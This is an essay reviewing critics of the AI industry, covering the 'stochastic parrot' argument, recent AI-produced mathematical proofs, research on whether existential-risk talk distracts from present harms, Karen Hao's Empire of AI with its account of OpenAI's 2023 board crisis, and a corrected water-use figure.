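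Reviewers split over the book. The *Guardian* reviewed it favorably, and Hao praised its "incredible wit and verve" on the cover. A lawyer reviewing it for LLRX, a legal research site, enjoyed the book's mockery of boosters who say AI might destroy humanity but oppose any limits on it. But the lawyer preferred *AI Snake Oil*, partly because its authors had used generative AI more and admitted that it was already useful. Bender and Hanna object even to minor uses of generative AI. When an interviewer who doesn't speak French told them that ChatGPT had helped him make the most of a short trip to Paris, they said he should have read French newspapers and asked people there for tips.

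### Parrots and proofs

Raju agrees with much of what Bender and Hanna write about greedy companies and biased algorithms, but he is puzzled that they say so little about real scientific progress. They describe how unscrupulous researchers misuse AI but leave out the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which was awarded partly for using AI to predict how proteins fold.

He also thinks the parrot comparison fails on its own terms. His example is a model trained only on written records of chess games, where a move looks like "d2d4", the starting square followed by the ending square. The records don't name the pieces. But there are far too many possible games to memorize, so if the model keeps making legal moves in new positions, it must have learned something about how chess works. Researchers have run this experiment with chess and, in more detail, with the board game Othello. When they looked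 inside the Othello model, they found that it had built its own representation of the game.

The same reasoning applies to ordinary language. A modern model has a vocabulary of more than 100,000 words and pieces of words, which allows over 10³⁰ sequences of six. That is far more than all the sentences anyone has ever written, so a model that responds sensibly to a long and unfamiliar question can't just be repeating what it has read. Raju concludes that language models have some understanding of the world, though it is limited and unlike ours. His argument works well against the claim that models only repeat text, as a parrot would. It is less decisive against Bender's point about the cat, because an Othello board is also just a pattern of symbols.

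The comparison is also dated. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) explains that learning to predict the next word is only one stage of training, and that the critics coined "stochastic parrot" when the later stages were still new.

Whatever the models understand, they can now solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. OpenAI released 372 results on 6 October 2026, a day that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, called one of the biggest in mathematical history. One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, finding an answer even slightly better than the one a standard method gives is as hard as some of the hardest problems computer scientists study. Another showed that a computer with very little memory gains nothing from making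 random choices.

Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She told him the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without help from AI, and that its citations were often irrelevant. She also said the proof introduced a completely new and bizarre code. Such a code is hard to reconcile with the view that the machine only recombines its sources.

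On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the prime numbers stray very little from the pattern mathematicians expect. The proof is 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a program that checks each logical step. Aaronson titled his post *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, and some readers missed the joke and told him off for insulting the models.

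Four days later OpenAI proved that no method can multiply two square tables of numbers, a basic operation in computing, fundamentally faster than one it had found in October. The method taught in school takes about n³ steps for tables with n rows, so doubling the number of rows means eight times the work. OpenAI's method takes about n^(9/4) steps, so doubling the rows means less than five times the work. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson wrote that he had never expected a proof of this kind to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open question in his field.

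Nobody can now maintain that these systems do nothing of scientific value. Bender and Hanna's claim that there is no solid evidence of progress toward general ability also looks much weaker, although proving theorems is only one ability. Their claim about understanding is harder to test this way. Lean checks only whether each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so mathematics is where a machine might get furthest by manipulating symbols without knowing what they refer to.

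De Toffoli and Duede come closest to defending Bender and Hanna's view in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a real proof is something people can share and learn from, and that the AI proofs give nobody any insight. Aaronson partly agrees, since he expects mathematicians to be satisfied only once they can reconstruct the ideas themselves, which may take years. But this objection concerns people's understanding, not the machine's, which is the subject of the parrot argument. A theorem is also useful before anyone can explain it. Many results in number theory depended on the Riemann hypothesis and are now proved.

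Bender and Hanna's warnings about corporate power still hold, and the mathematics arguably makes them more urgent. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) complains that companies are asking scientists to entrust their research to machines the companies control, and calls for democratic oversight. But the association worries because the technology is powerful, whereas Bender and Hanna think its apparent power is a deception. Their fear that AI's prestige will narrow science to questions the tools can handle also still holds, since the October results answered precisely stated questions and many sciences have few of those.

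The new theorems have no bearing on false arrests, unpaid artists or the people whose distressing work is flagging toxic text so that chatbots give polite answers. They also don't show that a chatbot can do a social worker's job. Bentham's Bulldog thinks Bender and Hanna contradict themselves when they say that AI is useless and that it is replacing writers. The two claims are consistent if employers are willing to sell something worse because it costs less, which is what Bender and Hanna accuse them of doing.

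Bender and Hanna's assurance that AI won't take people's jobs is more doubtful. Raju thinks their low opinion of the technology leads them to underestimate the danger to workers. He compares the programmers of Bengaluru with the textile workers of Mumbai and Ahmedabad, who were relatively privileged until the mills closed about forty years ago and they fell into poverty.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

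Marcus and Becker each make a version of the distraction argument, the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention away from the harms AI does now. Bender and Hanna go further and claim that talk of doom is meant to distract.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks the critics' argument into separate claims: that warnings of extinction raise investment in AI, let technology executives dominate the policy debate, help companies turn discussion toward the future, and lead politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that the warnings caused this, and they think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT set off both the investment and the worry. They add that executives signed the 2023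 extinction statement alongside many academics and others with no product to sell. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so he has a side in the dispute, but readers can check the paper's reasoning.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the argument on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and they registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants in the main groups each read five news headlines with short opening texts. Depending on the group, these warned of existential threats, described present harms, or praised AI's benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing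 various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

The headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who read these headlines also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms. In every group, people thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

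In the second experiment, however, the existential headlines lowered people's ratings of how much present harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing several hypotheses. The larger third experiment found no such drop. The evidence is therefore fairly good that a few alarming headlines don't crowd out other worries, at least right after people read them.

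Narayanan praised the study and said publicly that he had been wrong about the distraction argument, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished between distracting individuals, which the study tested, and distracting the coalitions that lobby for laws, and thought neither had happened. He saw many cases, starting with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, where people working on AI safety and those working on AI ethics had helped each other's cause, even though they mostly refused to work together.

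Zvi Mowshowitz, a safety writer, argued that the two worries usually reinforce each other. He said that learning a new reason to fear a technology rarely makes the old reasons less frightening, and that most measures against one kind of harm either help with the other or don't make it worse. He granted that a fixed budget forces a choice. He also complained that the ethics camp had made "safety" such an unpopular word in Washington that officials were less willing to hear about extinction. That complaint is in tension with his argument, because it is an example of work on one AI worry making it harder to address another.

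Hoes and Gilardi could not show what happens to money, lobbying or lawmakers' time. Survey respondents can give every risk a high score, whereas a minister has to leave something off the agenda. Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems, in the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, which is more careful than the paper's title. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes between survey responses and institutional decisions, and treats the question about institutions as open.

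The limited evidence from institutions is mixed. Biden's order covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more distant dangers. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave DAIR, Hanna's own institute, $1.1 million over two years, more per year than its previous grant. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. But that month Britain also held an international summit on AI safety, where three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk. The organizers said other bodies were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. We can't tell from any of this what funders and governments would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

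Bender and Hanna have not changed their position. In January 2026, Bender (2026) repeated in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "artificial intelligence" doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies. In September, she and Hanna mocked essays about superhuman AI by Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg in *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026), an episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. They returned to politics in *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), dated 16 November, four days before the Riemann announcement but nearly six weeks after OpenAI's first batch of proofs. Voters in the midterm elections had just turned against data centers, and Bender and Hanna accused leading Democrats of responding by moving closer to the tech industry and to "AI safety" grifters.

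## Hao: the AI industry as an empire

Bender and Hanna think AI companies are selling something much weaker than it looks. Karen Hao is more concerned with the power these companies already have, whether or not AGI ever arrives. She has an engineering degree from MIT and began reporting on OpenAI in 2019. According to the website for her book *Empire of AI*, she at first saw OpenAI as "the good guys".

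Hao conducted 300 interviews with about 260 people for her reporting, according to *Decolonizing the Future*, an interview with her by Hendrix (2025). About 90 of those people were current or former OpenAI staff, and another 40 came from Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Scale AI. Altman would not speak to her.

### What Hao means by an empire

The idea came from "AI Colonialism", a series Hao wrote for *MIT Technology Review*. She had noticed that companies from rich countries kept going to poorer countries for cheap labor, or for data that local privacy laws barely protected. Face recognition companies, for example, collected Black people's faces in South Africa while critics were faulting their software for working badly on dark skin. Hao at first called the whole industry an empire, but in the book she calls each large company one, because empires compete and each justifies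 its growth by pointing to worse rivals.

Her main example of cheap labor is Mophat Okinyi, who worked in Kenya for an outsourcing firm called Sama. OpenAI needed people to sort examples for a filter that would stop its models from producing toxic text. Okinyi's team handled sexual content, and at one point he had a quota of 15,000 pieces a month. The workers had to read each passage closely enough to decide whether it described abuse and whether the abuse involved children. Some passages came from the internet, and AI models had written others at OpenAI's request. Okinyi lost his sense of who he was, and his wife left him and took his stepdaughter.

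Hao contrasts the $2 an hour that such work paid with the million-dollar pay packages of OpenAI's researchers, and says only ideology can explain the difference. That is too strong, because few people can do the researchers' job and wages in Kenya are low. But neither fact explains why such a rich company couldn't pay more for work that did people so much harm.

Hao recalls that when she reported this story for the *Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI replied that the work was necessary for its mission of benefiting humanity. She compares this to the European empires' claim that they were civilizing the people they ruled and bringing them salvation. OpenAI presented itself as the good alternative to Google, then argued that it had to build ever larger models to stay ahead.

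The companies also control research. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, but Hao writes that it has cut off access to its work and led the rest of the industry to stop sharing meaningful technical details. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes this charge from an *Atlantic* article that Hao adapted from the book. The secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check the companies' claims about their models.

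To report on natural resources, Hao went to Cerrillos, a municipality in greater Santiago where Google wanted to build a data center. Local activists read all 347 pages of Google's environmental filing and found that the building could use 169 liters of drinking water a second. Chile was nine years into a drought. It had also privatized most of its water under the dictatorship, and Cerrillos had one of the few public supplies left. The people Google sent from its headquarters to calm the opposition spoke only English.

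Hao's closest historical parallel is the British East India Company, which started as a trading business, used its economic power to gain political power, and ended up ruling much of India with the Crown's support. She thinks Silicon Valley and the American government are now using each other in a similar way. Unlike the East India Company, Google has no army and had to apply for a permit, so the comparison describes very unequal bargaining better than it describes a new conquest.

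Her alternative is to redistribute power. She used to recommend federal regulation, but she told Hendrix she no longer expects leadership from the top. She wants people to withhold the data, labor, land, energy and water that the companies need. Artists can sue, or alter their images so that models trained on them get worse. Workers can strike, as Hollywood's writers did, and towns can refuse a data center or demand something in return for hosting it. She admits she doesn't have specific recommendations for every case.

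The best evidence for this approach comes from Uruguay, where the environment ministry refused to reveal how much water another planned Google data center would use. A researcher named Daniel Pena sued under the water clause of the constitution and won. The disclosed figure was two million gallons a day, and thousands of people protested. Google later switched to a cooling system that uses no water and cut the project to a third of its original size. This suggests that local resistance can work, though it is hard to reconcile with the idea of an all-powerful empire.

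Hao objects to the kind of AI that Silicon Valley builds, with enormous models that need huge amounts of resources. She doesn't want to abolish AI, and she told Hendrix there are many ways it could help people live dignified lives, although a hostile reader claimed that her thesis requires AI to have no benefits.

### OpenAI's safety faction

In *Gods and Demons*, the book's tenth chapter, Hao explains how fear of AI became influential inside OpenAI. Many of the company's safety staff had joined effective altruism early. She introduces the movement with a calculation by William MacAskill, who argued in 2013 that taking a high-paying job and donating the money could do forty times as much good as working for a charity. He assumed that a rich donor could fund two charity workers, each at an organization ten times as effective as the one the donor would have joined, producing twenty units of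 good. He also assumed that half the good the donor would have done as a charity worker would have happened anyway, so working for the charity would add only half a unit. Hao calls the numbers arbitrary.

The movement did have substantial money, however. The Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave through what became Open Philanthropy, whose AI safety grants were guided by the movement's priorities. It also gave OpenAI at least $30 million in the lab's early years, according to Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board*. In 2022 the crypto billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried promised to give away at least $100 million through a new fund. Spending on AI safety research passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that a year over the previous seven years. Bankman-Fried's company collapsed later in 2022, and a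 court sent him to prison for fraud. Many people in tech then dropped the effective altruist label, but Hao thinks the movement's social networks and ideas survived.

By then OpenAI had split. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left and announced Anthropic in 2021, an event Hao calls "The Divorce". Amodei took the possibility of an AI catastrophe much more seriously than Altman did. He also thought Altman had not been fully open about a deal with Microsoft and told people whatever would win their agreement. Amodei thought this behavior could endanger humanity because of what Altman was building.

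Many of the safety staff also felt that Altman had turned their research against its purpose. Much of what made OpenAI rich had begun as safety work, including the technique of training models on human ratings of their answers.

Hao then describes the boosters, whose movement had started largely as a joke about effective altruists. People called the two sides Doomers and Boomers, and Hao says both were "preaching from the same bible". Like Bender and Hanna, she thinks both sides assumed that AGI was coming, and she adds that each side thought its own members were the right people to control it.

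This fits Anthropic well, since its founders feared advanced AI and started a company to build it. But like Bender and Hanna's version, it doesn't fit the safety writers who want to stop development, and Hao herself mentions them.

A more basic objection is that Hao treats belief in AGI as a faith without asking whether it is true. In this chapter she attributes the belief to money, friendship, pandemic anxiety and a search for purpose. She writes of dogmas and indoctrination, and calls rogue AI "theoretical". She mentions that the jump in ability from the model GPT-2 to GPT-3 alarmed people, but only as one more reason the movement grew, and she doesn't consider whether the alarm was justified. The progress of the past year makes that question harder to ignore.

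Hao could reply that her case against the companies holds whether or not AGI is coming. If AGI is a fantasy, the companies are taking water and labor for no purpose, and if it is coming, a handful of executives will control it. That is a good defense of the empire argument, but it doesn't justify dismissing the safety staff as believers, because whether their warnings deserve attention depends on whether the warnings are correct.

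### The November 2023 board crisis

OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid", but he was back within a week. An early explanation for the firing was fear of AI. The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* linked the remaining directors to effective altruism, though an OpenAI spokesman denied that any of them were effective altruists.

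Hao's account centers on Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who also sat on the board. By the summer of 2023 he thought AGI was close and was spending half his time on safety. He told new researchers that the company would build a bunker before releasing AGI, because governments would want the technology badly enough to put its makers in danger. He was also losing faith in Altman, because he thought Altman's behavior was slowing research and ruining any chance of sound decisions about safety. He told three other directors that Altman shouldn't have "the finger on the button for AGI". Those directors had already found that Altman was keeping things from them, including a breach of the company's safety review rules.

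In *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, Hetzner and Ivanova (2025) note that Hao gives much of the responsibility to Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The two apparently moved too slowly and failed to win over other executives. The board never clearly explained why it had acted, and some employees feared losing the chance to sell shares worth millions. When OpenAI seemed about to collapse, Sutskever begged his fellow directors to reconsider.

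Keach Hagey names the same people in *The Optimist* but puts more weight on particular lies. Zvi Mowshowitz went through an excerpt from her book in *OpenAI #12* and listed the evidence:

- Altman said a joint safety board had approved three improvements to GPT-4, but the director Helen Toner found that it had approved only one.
- Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and Altman didn't tell the directors.
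- Altman owned OpenAI's investment fund and hadn't told the directors that either. He said the arrangement was temporary and for tax reasons.
- Altman told Sutskever that another director, Tasha McCauley, wanted Toner off the board. McCauley had said no such thing.

Sutskever collected dozens of examples, many with screenshots from Murati's work messages. The directors kept quiet about their evidence largely to protect her. When they asked Murati to replace Altman, they didn't even tell her why they had fired him, and she soon turned against them.

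Mowshowitz concludes that the firing was about ordinary misconduct and had nothing to do with existential risk. As a safety writer he has a stake in that conclusion, but the directors' statements mostly support it. Toner told an interviewer in 2024 that the four who fired Altman "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Fortune, 2024).

More evidence came out in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. Sutskever confirmed that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had accused him, in a 52-page document, of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).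 Altman denied being dishonest, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*.

Still, Mowshowitz separates honesty from safety too sharply. Two of the incidents on his list concern safety reviews, and Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. The board had evidence of dishonesty that might have got any chief executive fired. For Sutskever, at least, the dishonesty mattered more because of what he thought OpenAI was about to build. Hao makes that motive clearer than Hagey does, but Hagey better explains the board's grounds for firing Altman.

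Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* starts from the rivalry between Altman and DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis. According to Publishers Weekly's summary, Altman believed humanity would benefit if OpenAI built the technology as soon as possible, so he gave up its nonprofit status to get funding from Microsoft. Hassabis followed a similar path. That history helps explain the commercial pressure on OpenAI before the crisis, but it doesn't show whether dishonesty or fear of AI motivated the directors. Hao thinks the pressure came from the pursuit of scale itself and that replacing Altman would not have removed it.

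### The water error

In the first edition, Hao wrote that the data center in Cerrillos could use more than one thousand times as much water as the municipality's 88,000 residents. She told Hendrix the same thing. Andy Masley, a blogger who writes about AI and the environment, noticed that the comparison couldn't be right. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, Masley (2025) worked backward from her endnote.

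Google's 169 liters a second comes to 5.33 billion liters a year. Hao had divided this by the residents' use in 2019, which a document from the local water agency appeared to give as 5.1 million liters. But that would mean each resident used about 0.16 liters a day, less than a glass, for drinking, cooking and washing. The agency had reported cubic meters, which are 1,000 liters each, so the residents had used 5.1 billion liters and the right ratio was 1.045.

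Hao and Masley discussed the figure in the comments under his post. Hao said the numbers had seemed strange to her too, and that her Chilean collaborator had asked the agency about the units and received no answer. They used the figure after local journalists and organizations supported it. That was a bad decision, since simple division would have shown that the journalists were wrong. But Hao had her collaborator ask again, and in December 2025 she published a correction and took full responsibility (Hao, 2025).

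Masley also objected to the 169-liter figure because it was the most water Google could draw, and companies ask for enough to cover the hottest day with every machine running. Google's data centers at The Dalles, Oregon, had permission to draw about the same amount but used only about a fifth of it.

| Assumption | Data center's use per year | Compared with residents' use |
|---|---|---|
| Full permit, residents' use in the wrong unit | 5.33 billion liters | 1,045 times |
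| Full permit, residents' use in the right unit | 5.33 billion liters | 1.045 times |
| One fifth of the permit | 1.07 billion liters | 0.21 times |

Masley assumed that the data center would use somewhat more than a fifth of the water its permit allowed, and estimated that this would add 3 percent to demand on the water system, which serves about 650,000 people. He made a small error of his own, giving a million gallons a day as 1.77 billion liters a year when it is about 1.4 billion. The correct increase is about 2.6 percent, and at the full permitted amount it would be nearly 10 percent.

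Hao refused to discount the figure. She said researchers don't agree on what discount to apply to an unbuilt data center, and that companies can ask for more water later. Amazon, for instance, asked the government of Aragon in Spain to raise the water limit at three existing data centers by 48 percent. Her corrected sentence says the data center "could use" more water than the residents, which is accurate, but readers would learn more if it also gave the likely figure.

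Her second correction concerned her claim that AI worldwide could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. That estimate, from researchers at the University of California, Riverside, was for withdrawal, which means all the water taken from a source. Consumption is only the part that doesn't go back, mostly because it evaporates. Power plants withdraw a great deal of water to make electricity for AI and return most of it. The researchers put consumption at 100 to 158 billion gallons, about a tenth as much. Hao changed "consume" to "use" and compared the total with what Britain withdraws, but her new paragraph still leaves out the consumption estimate.

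Masley praised the corrections, though he still disagreed with some of her presentation. He had argued that the chapter's comparison of data centers to colonial plunder failed without the false figure, because a country may reasonably trade some water for taxable industry. He is right that the numbers no longer show plunder, but the residents' complaint doesn't depend on the data center using a thousand times as much water as they do. They objected to a foreign company taking drinking water during a drought, after an approval process that Hao describes as largely a rubber stamp. One commenter even thought the true ratio was more worrying, because a data center that uses as much water as the residents could leave them short, whereas a supply large enough for a thousand times their needs could easily cover them too.

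So the error badly weakened Hao's evidence that AI takes resources on a colonial scale, but her reporting on Kenyan workers, corporate secrecy and OpenAI's sense of mission did not depend on it.

### Prizes and reviews

*Empire of AI* was a *New York Times* bestseller and won Hao the National Book Critics Circle Award, the *LA Times* Book Award and the New York Public Library's Helen Bernstein award for journalism, among others. The *Financial Times*, *The Economist* and *Scientific American* named it one of the year's best books. Tim Wu, a law professor and former White House official, called it "excellent and deeply reported" in the *New York Times*. *Jacobin* praised Hao for focusing on AI's present problems instead of hypothetical future ones, which safety writers see as the book's flaw.

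Less friendly reviewers mostly object to her conclusions. *Asking important questions about AI*, in Position Papers, finds her environmental criticism too harsh, since every industry has some impact and an author could write a similar chapter about wind turbines. Tibor Dessewffy shares her alarm about the direction of AI development, but argues in *Too early to tell* that nobody can yet know what form the technology will take.

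Few safety writers reviewed the book. Transformer, a news site sympathetic to AI safety, reviewed it jointly with Hagey's. The review opens with what the two books reveal about Altman, whom it describes as having "a concerning habit of dishonesty, deception, and manipulation". Mowshowitz's long post was about the excerpt from Hagey's book. Safety writers had good reason to welcome Hao's reporting on OpenAI, since it supports their view that the company's leaders need outside control. They have responded much less to her claim that the people raising the alarm belong to a rival sect of the same religion.
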